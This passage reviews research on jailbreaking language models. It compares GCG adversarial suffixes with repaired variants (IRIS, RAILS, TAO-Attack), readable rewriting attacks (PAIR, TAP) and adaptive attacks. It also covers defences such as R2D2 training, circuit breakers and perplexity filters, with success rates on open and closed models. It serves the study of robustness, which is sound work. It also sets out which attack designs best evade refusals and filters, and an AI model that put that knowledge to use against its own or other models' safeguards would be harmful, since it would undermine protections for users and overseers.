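In HarmBench, GCG clearly missed better suffixes for Llama-2-70B. Mazeika and colleagues optimized suffixes for many requests directly on that model, and those suffixes worked on 5.5% of standard requests. Suffixes optimized only on the two smaller Llama 2 models and two Vicuna models worked on 15.2%. The direct search should have been able to do at least as well. The result also shows that some transfer within the Llama 2 family is possible.

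Modified versions of GCG also show that the models' resistance depended heavily on the form of the attack. In *SlotGCG* (2026), ordinary GCG succeeded 52% of the time on Llama-2-7B, while several modified versions reached 90%. One reached 94% on Llama-2-13B, the model on which GCG had barely worked for Meade and colleagues. The modified attacks could insert text at other points in the request as well as at the end, so these results do not show that equally good suffixes exist.

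An attack can also do worse when a different team runs it. Meade and colleagues found that BEAST worked on 35.8% of new requests to Vicuna-7B, compared with 84.4% in the paper that introduced it. A low success rate from one implementation is therefore weak evidence of how well the strongest possible attack would work.

### Training on fresh suffixes

The most direct way to make a model resist suffixes is to train it on them. Jain and colleagues tried adversarial training with a fixed set of handwritten attacks, but it hardly helped against GCG. Mazeika and colleagues later developed Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which keeps updating the suffixes as the model changes during training.

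GCG is normally too slow for this, since one suffix for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 20 minutes on a single high-end graphics processor. Starting eight searches from scratch in each of 500 training rounds would take over 1,300 processor-hours. R2D2 saves time by keeping a pool of 180 requests with partly optimized suffixes. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw eight requests from the pool and improve their suffixes with five steps of GCG against the current model.
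2. Train the model to refuse those eight requests despite the suffixes, and train it on ordinary conversations at the same time so that it stays useful.
3. Return the improved suffixes to the pool. After every 50 rounds, replace a fifth of the pool with fresh starts to keep the attacks varied.

The whole run took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours.

The training minimizes the sum of three losses. If *p* is the probability of the affirmative opening that GCG wants and *q* is the probability of a fixed refusal, the first two are

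−log(1 − *p*) and −log *q*.

If a suffix has raised *p* to 0.9 and left *q* at 0.05, the losses are about 2.3 and 3.0. If training then lowers *p* to 0.05 and raises *q* to 0.9, they fall to about 0.05 and 0.1. The other loss measures how well the model reproduces good answers in ordinary conversations.

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr, which was trained from the same base model. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench's 200 standard requests. PAIR and TAP use another language model to repeatedly rewrite the request in readable English, based on the target's replies.

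| Attack | Zephyr | R2D2 model | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG, one suffix per request | 90.5% | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| GCG, one suffix for many requests | 82.7% | 0.5% | 20.0% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 83.4% | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% | 7.5% |
| TAP | 83.0% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

R2D2 stopped GCG almost completely but gave little protection against TAP. On Llama 2, by contrast, GCG was the strongest attack and readable rewrites rarely worked. A model can therefore resist one kind of attack but not another. In image research, a gradient-free attack outperforming a gradient-based one was a warning sign of gradient masking. The same result is weaker evidence of masking here, because TAP rewrites the whole request and so tests a different weakness.

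GCG also failed to reach a low loss on the R2D2 model, either because no good suffix existed or because the search could not find one.

R2D2 seems to have taught the model partly to refuse prompts containing gibberish, much as a perplexity filter would. Of HarmBench's contextual requests, which come with background text, the model answered 48.0% without an attack, 21.0% with a suffix optimized on it for each request, and none with suffixes from other models. If R2D2 had only taught the model to recognize harmful requests, adding a suffix should not have made it refuse so many more. An outsider who tested such a model only with suffixes would overestimate how safe it was.

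It is uncertain how much R2D2 reduces a model's usefulness. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct, but Mistral AI trained that model differently, so the gap does not isolate the effect of R2D2. Zephyr would have been a closer comparison. The score also doesn't measure how often the R2D2 model refuses harmless requests.

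Circuit breakers, which Zou and others introduced in 2024, act on the model's internal activations. The method trains the model to redirect activations that lead to harmful content, which makes the answer incoherent regardless of the prompt. In principle, this should depend less on the particular attacks used in training, though attackers later had some success against it by changing the objective of their search.

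### Model size and computing power

Larger models are not necessarily harder to attack. In HarmBench, GCG succeeded on 34.5% of standard requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 28.0% to the 13-billion version and 36.0% to the 70-billion version. Mazeika and colleagues found that robustness varied much more between model families than within them, and concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size.

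*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie et al., 2024) studied the effect of model size more systematically, mostly in text classifiers, where a successful attack is easy to define. Without safety training, the effect of size depended on the task. GCG made the smallest Pythia model misclassify nearly every film review, but succeeded less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Among Qwen2.5 chat models, which have safety training, resistance to GCG on harmful requests rose steadily with size up to 14 billion parameters.

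They also trained classifiers on fresh GCG suffixes. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to become as robust as smaller ones.

The protection carried over to the BEAST attack. Larger models kept most of their protection when the attack text was near the end of the input rather than at the very end, but no model reliably resisted attack text placed at the beginning. As with R2D2, training against one form of attack protected best against similar ones.

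No amount of this training made a classifier immune, because the attacker could always search for longer. Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needed to fool a spam classifier 2% of the time. If *D* is the computation spent on adversarial training, the attacker's requirement grows roughly in proportion to

*D*^*s*,

with *s* below 1 for every model size. If *s* were 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's spending would raise the attacker's cost by only about 41%. The attacker therefore had the advantage at any fixed size. Larger models raised the attacker's starting cost, however, and the researchers think defenders could eventually come out ahead if that trend continues. On this view, robustness is a matter of how much an attack costs, and a model that resists 500 steps of GCG may not resist 5,000.

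### Newer open models

Direct attacks on more recent open models have had very different results. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports average harmfulness scores of only 0.049 and 0.026 for universal suffixes on Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The models changed the subject instead of refusing, so these scores reflect a poorly aimed attack as much as effective safety training. In *SlotGCG*, by contrast, ordinary GCG succeeded 68% of the time on a Qwen2.5 model.

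Llama 3.1 is similar. In the same experiments, a universal suffix had a moderate effect on the 8-billion-parameter version. In *Sockpuppetting*, GCG worked about as well as sending the plain request, on both Llama 3.1 and a Gemma model. That version of GCG stopped early if it found no better candidates for a while, which may have weakened it, so the paper warns against treating its results as the limit of what GCG can do.

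GCG had succeeded only 4.0% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B, but Tan and colleagues found that it succeeded 12.3% of the time on requests for harmful computer code. They suggest that the model's written reasoning is worse at recognizing harm in code. They think the model's size explains the low overall rate, which fits the Qwen2.5 results of Howe and colleagues but not the Llama 2 results in HarmBench.

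GCG still works well on a current model when the attacker wants something other than a harmful answer. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. Suffixes optimized on Qwen3-4B made it follow the hidden instructions 61.3% of the time when optimized for one task and 47.5% when optimized for many. The rates were 24.7% and 36.0% on the larger Qwen3-32B, and below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

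Prompt injection suffixes transferred to the closed models as poorly as jailbreak suffixes did, even though refusal of harmful requests is not the main obstacle in prompt injection. The developers may have trained these models to resist injected instructions as well as harmful requests. But the sharp drop in transfer outside the Qwen family would also be expected if suffixes depend on similarities between related models, so failure to transfer is weak evidence of robust safety training.

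### What developers have disclosed

Public descriptions of safety training are rarely detailed enough to show whether a company trains on optimized suffixes. According to Mazeika and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 2 Chat against several rounds of attacks written by people, and the GPT and Claude models also had extensive adversarial testing and safety training. Their account does not show whether any of the attacks came from a search like GCG. Howe and colleagues call adversarial training an industry standard, and *Sockpuppetting* suggests that newer models are probably trained against well-known attacks such as GCG. Neither paper cites a developer's account of such training.

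Llama 2 resisted optimized suffixes better than most open models without any known training on such suffixes, so a closed model could also resist them without that training. To find out how well its model resists them, a company would have to run GCG on the model's own weights, which no one outside the company can do.

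## Whether changed attacks succeed where GCG fails

Nearly all the low success rates on later closed models were measured with GCG or a close variant. Those models may have become hard to jailbreak in general, or GCG may have become a poor way to attack them. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by trying other attacks on the same models.

### Adding refusal to the objective

GCG searches for text that makes an affirmative opening more likely. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) added a second goal, keeping the source model's activations away from the refusal direction, and called the new objective IRIS. They report that, with Llama-3-8B as the only source model, a single prompt worked on 76% of requests to GPT-4o. The rates on OpenAI's reasoning models were 54% for o1-mini, 48% for o1-preview and 66%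 for o3-mini. Luo and Han's five GCG suffixes together had reached 12.7% on GPT-4o.

The refusal term explains less of this gap than the paper's title suggests. The researchers ran IRIS with two search methods, GCG and AutoDAN. GCG starts from filler and produces gibberish, while AutoDAN starts from a handwritten jailbreak and evolves it into other readable prompts. The rates above all come from AutoDAN. The table shows how often one prompt worked on 50 AdvBench requests that the search had not used.

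| Search method | Refusal term | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | no | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GCG | yes | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | no | 72% | 14% | 60% | 56% |
| AutoDAN | yes | 90% | 52% | 86% | 76% |

Ordinary GCG did as badly here as in other tests, so the changed attacks' high success rates do not contradict the low rates reported for GCG elsewhere. On GPT-4o, adding the refusal term raised the success rate of either search method by 20 points, while switching from GCG to AutoDAN raised it by 54. GCG with the refusal term, which still produces gibberish, reached 22%, not far from the 13% that Luo and Han measured for DSN, which also suppresses refusals. On GPT-4, however, the refusal term helped GCG more than switching to AutoDAN did.

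The "single prompt" in Huang and colleagues' results is the best of 50, each optimized on one request. They define the best prompt as the one that works on the most requests, separately for each pair of source and target models. They optimized the prompts without using the target, but if they followed that definition on the closed models, choosing the best one took 2,500 replies from each target. In that case, an attacker who couldn't send that many queries would do worse.

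In their o1-mini tests, 538 of 2,500 combinations of prompt and request succeeded, or about 22%, compared with 54% for the chosen prompt. A filter stopped 1,023 of the messages before the model could answer, and the model itself refused the other 939. The chosen prompt got past the filter on 48 of 50 requests, which explains part of its advantage.

Llama Guard 2 judged these tests, and people corrected some of its mistakes. On the 200 standard requests in HarmBench, the same prompts worked on GPT-4o 56% of the time according to HarmBench's classifier and 44% according to Llama Guard 2. The success rate on GPT-4o therefore ranges from 44% to 76%, depending on the requests and the judge, and even 44% is far above any rate GCG has achieved on that model.

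The nearest thing to an outside check is on AutoDAN without the refusal term, which worked on 28% of requests to o3-mini in this study. Lin and colleagues, using Qwen3-8B as the source model, measured 16.0% on o4-mini. The models differ, but the comparison gives some reason to treat the IRIS rates as the high end of what such an attack achieves.

Picking the best of 50 also helps to explain an older puzzle. On Llama-2-7B, GCG suffixes worked on 34% of the requests they were optimized for, yet the best of the 50 worked on 88% of all the requests. This makes it more plausible that Zou and colleagues' 84% on the same model came from a lucky run. (Huang and colleagues chose and tested this suffix on the same requests, which inflates the 88% slightly.)

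### Repairing GCG without changing its aim

*Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes GCG's poor transfer to needless constraints in its objective. GCG optimizes for one exact opening, though a jailbroken model might naturally begin its answer with different words. It also scores every token of that opening, so a suffix scores worse if the model adds a line break or puts a heading in bold. The search therefore works partly to override the source model's usual wording and formatting, which other models may not share.

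They removed the first constraint by asking the model in plain words to begin with the chosen opening, and the second by scoring only the first few tokens. With Llama-3-8B as the source model, the average success rate on seven other models rose from 18.4% to 50.3%.

Nearly all of this gain came from the plain request. That change alone gave an average of 44.8%, while scoring fewer tokens alone lowered the average to 14.1%. The comparison does not include the plain request without optimized text. In 2023, a similar handwritten instruction had raised GPT-4's rate from 8.0% to 13.1%. That increase equals most of the improvement Yang and colleagues obtained on a later version of GPT-4, so the optimized text may have contributed little to their result.

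Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, changed the search instead. Their method, RAILS, tries random token swaps and keeps the best. Because it doesn't calculate gradients, the source models don't have to share a tokenizer as they do in GCG, so they can be more varied. RAILS also saves suffixes as it searches, then checks which ones made the source models give harmful answers and sends up to 20 of those to the target.

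On Llama 2, the random search alone succeeded 42% of the time, about the same as GCG's 45%. With a stricter loss and a choice among the saved suffixes, a single suffix succeeded 78% of the time. Most of the gain came from choosing among the suffixes. GCG probably misses good suffixes too, because it keeps only the one with the lowest loss.

*TAO-Attack* (2026) penalizes replies that open affirmatively but then refuse or turn harmless during its search for a suffix. With suffixes optimized directly on Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on every test request, while GCG succeeded on 54%.

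The next table shows how the three methods did on closed models, alongside the GCG rate that each paper gives for the same target.

| Changed attack | Source models | Target | GCG | Changed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8% | 72.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4 Turbo | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| RAILS | Llama 2, Vicuna, Qwen | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.5% | 82.9% |
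| RAILS | Llama 3, Vicuna, Qwen | GPT-4 Turbo | 19.5% | 22.0% |
| RAILS | Llama 2, Vicuna, Qwen | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.5% | 51.2% |
| TAO-Attack | Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30% | 82% |
| TAO-Attack | Vicuna-7B | GPT-4 Turbo | 0% | 8% |
| TAO-Attack | Vicuna-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4% | 6% |
| TAO-Attack | Vicuna-7B | Gemini 2 Flash | 0% | 4% |

All three methods raised success rates greatly on GPT-3.5 but only slightly on GPT-4 Turbo. TAO-Attack concedes that its rates on the newer models "remain low", and even these are slightly inflated because the test included the 25 requests used in the search. Yang and colleagues likewise say that strong targets remain a significant challenge. TAO-Attack is the clearest evidence that a better optimizer is not enough, since it broke every open model in its main test but rarely transferred to any model except GPT-3.5.

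The RAILS percentages are consistent with a set of 41 requests, so its 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo means nine successes, about one more than GCG's rate would give. RAILS also had up to 20 tries per request. For each target, Nurlanov and colleagues report the result from whichever set of source models did best. The set that gave 51.2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro gave only 12.2% on GPT-4 Turbo.

A repaired suffix attack did well on only one later model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Adding source models seems to have helped there, because attacks optimized on Llama 2 alone succeeded 31.7% of the time. On GPT-4 Turbo, adding Vicuna and Qwen to Llama 2 lowered the rate from 14.6% to 12.2%, a difference of one request. The researchers call optimizing across tokenizers the key driver of transfer, but the evidence for this is much stronger on Gemini than on GPT-4.

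They also found that long suffixes worked best on the source model, while short ones transferred best. This is consistent with the overfitting that Zou and colleagues suspected, since a longer suffix gives the search more tokens to adjust to the source model's peculiarities.

The choice of requests can change these rates more than repairing the attack does. When Yang and colleagues tried the same prompts on AIR-Bench, a benchmark built from laws and company policies, ordinary GCG succeeded on 28.1% of requests to GPT-4 and their version succeeded on 59.4%. They don't report success rates without an attack, and GPT-4 may answer many of those requests anyway.

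Attacks that change the search still produce abnormal-looking text. Nurlanov and colleagues tested a perplexity filter with a threshold that would reject 5% of real users' prompts. With the filter in place, RAILS succeeded on 38% of requests to Llama 2, compared with 14% for GCG and none for BEAST. The filter stopped more than half of the RAILS attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but let through more gibberish than Jain and colleagues' results would suggest. This was a direct attack on an open model, so it doesn't show what would get past a filter on a closed service. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a windowed filter can still detect their prompts.

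### Readable prompts

Lin and colleagues developed an attack that produces ordinary sentences. They trained a small program to choose how a language model such as GPT-4 should reword a request, for instance by shortening it or adding an appeal to authority. They rewarded the program when Qwen3-8B's attention was low on the harmful words in the request and higher on harmful words in its own reasoning.

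Prompts that had worked on Qwen3-8B succeeded on 64.0% of requests to o4-mini and 71.3% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 2.0% and 2.7% for GCG suffixes from the same source.

Part of that difference arose before the transfer test, because the new attack also did far better than GCG on Qwen3-8B, succeeding on 96.0% of requests. If the closed-model rates are measured over all requests, dividing them by each attack's rate on Qwen3-8B shows that 67% of the new attack's successful prompts also worked on o4-mini and 74% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 9% and 13% for GCG.

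Older readable attacks also transferred better than GCG, even when they were fairly weak on the open-weight model. PAIR succeeded on only 32.0% of requests to Qwen3-8B, not much more than GCG, but it reached 18.7% on o4-mini and 27.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. By the same calculation, 58% of its successful prompts carried over to o4-mini and 85% to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Readable prompts may transfer because models learn similar meanings. An appeal to authority means much the same thing to every capable model, whereas the effect of a meaningless string may depend on details of the model used to produce it. Another possible explanation is that the closed services filtered out the GCG suffixes but let the readable prompts through. Lin and colleagues found that their attack's success rate stayed at 96.0% with a perplexity filter in front of Qwen3-8B, so a similar filter could have had this effect. The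 transfer rates fit both explanations.

In HarmBench, GCG did better than PAIR or TAP on Llama 2, so readable attacks are not stronger on every model. But an attacker now has little reason to prefer GCG. On Qwen3-8B, GCG took 6,480 seconds (nearly two hours) per successful attack, while the new method took 10.8 seconds, after about 15 hours of training.

### Attacks that adapt to the target

Transferred prompts are fixed before they reach the target. An adaptive attacker instead rewrites the request after reading the target's refusals, which needs only ordinary access to the service. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. An open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks, and an attack counted as successful only if at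 least four of five judge models classified the reply as harmful.

| Attack | How it works | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | explores many rewrites, guided by replies | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR | repeatedly rewrites, guided by replies | 7.7% | 4.7% (partial run) | not run |
| Persuasion | rewrites once, without feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | codes, ciphers, role play | 0.2% | 0.04% | not run |

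The study did not include optimized suffixes. The most similar attacks it tested were the fixed disguises, which also don't adapt to the target's replies. They almost never worked in about 47,000 attempts on each of two models. Adaptive attacks worked far more often, though on fewer than one request in ten. TAP's 8.5% is the success rate for a whole search on one request, which involves many messages to the target, not for a single message.

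Fable 5's TAP success rate was lower largely because it often returned nothing. It replied to 56.1% of the TAP attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a reply, the success rates were 9.7% for Fable 5, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. A missing reply protects potential victims as well as a refusal does, but it could come from a filter around the model rather than from the model itself.

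Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst, mainly because simple persuasion worked on it. In Mitra's tests, Gemma 3 was also easier to attack than an older version. However, Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, which may explain some of the difference.

The five-judge rule makes these rates much lower than a single judge would. For PAIR on Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the replies that the scorer used during the attack had flagged as successes. That scorer alone would have put the success rate at about 49% instead of 7.7%. The gap between these results and the 64.0% on o4-mini, where GPT-4 was the only judge, therefore can't be read as a difference in robustness. (GPT-4 did agree closely with people in that study, so it may have been a better judge than Franco's scorer.)

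### Low rates and repeated attempts

A model can resist more than 90% of attempts and still give way to a persistent attacker. How easily it does so depends on whether the successes are spread evenly over the requests. The earlier formula for repeated tries used a single chance *p*. If each request *i* has its own chance *pᵢ*, the reported success rate is the average of *pᵢ*, and the share of requests that succeed at least once in *K* independent attempts is

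1 − average of (1 − *pᵢ*)^*K*.

Suppose the reported success rate is 5%. If each attempt has a 5% chance on every request, ten attempts will succeed on about 40% of requests, and 45 attempts on about 90%. But the same 5% could mean that each attempt has a 50% chance on one request in ten and no chance on the rest. In that case, ten attempts will succeed on just under 10% of requests, and further attempts will add almost nothing.

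When Huang and colleagues counted a HarmBench request as a success if any of their 50 IRIS prompts worked, the success rate rose from 56% to 83% on GPT-4o and from 26% to 58% on GPT-4. Trying many prompts helped a lot, but 42% of requests to GPT-4 still failed with all 50.

On AdvBench, GCG's success rate on GPT-3.5 rose from 20% with one suffix to 70% when any of 50 suffixes from the same source could count as a success. The rate on GPT-4o stayed at 2%, so it can't be explained by a poor choice of suffix.

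Franco found that successful attacks on the Claude models usually needed only one or two rewrites, and that longer searches gained little. This suggests that the models are vulnerable mainly on certain requests, at least to that attacker and those methods. Someone who needs one specific answer might therefore fail however long they try, but anyone willing to accept any harmful answer can switch to another request. Even Fable 5 gave 393 confirmed harmful answers when attacked with TAP.

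### Broader robustness or resistance to one attack

The comparisons on GPT-4o and o4-mini suggest that neither model is robust to jailbreaks in general. Huang and colleagues had a 2% success rate on GPT-4o with GCG and 76% with their best readable prompt, using the same source model, requests and judge for both. A model that reliably recognized harmful requests would not show such a gap. The open model trained with R2D2 similarly resisted GCG but not TAP.

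But in the same experiment, all four attacks succeeded less often on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5. The two gibberish attacks fell from 20% to 2% and from 86% to 22%, while the two readable ones fell from 72% to 56% and from 90% to 76%. So GPT-4o is probably somewhat more resistant to attacks in general, and much more resistant to optimized gibberish. The results don't show whether the larger improvement came from the model's training, from a filter, or from GPT-4o being less similar to the source model than GPT-3.5 was.

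A low GCG success rate is weak evidence that a model is robust, even when the attacker has the weights. GCG run directly on a Llama 3 model defended with circuit breakers, which act on the model's activations, succeeded on 2.5% of HarmBench requests. An IRIS prompt optimized on the ordinary Llama 3, without using the defended model, succeeded on 25%.

The evidence for broader robustness is stronger for the Claude models, because every attack method in Franco's study had a low success rate, including those that adapt to the target. The size of the improvement is still uncertain. Claude 2 already resisted nearly all transferred suffixes in 2023, and Franco tested no models from that period or from other companies, so the study has no baseline for measuring a long-term gain. In its one comparison between Fable 5 and a later model, the later model was less robust.
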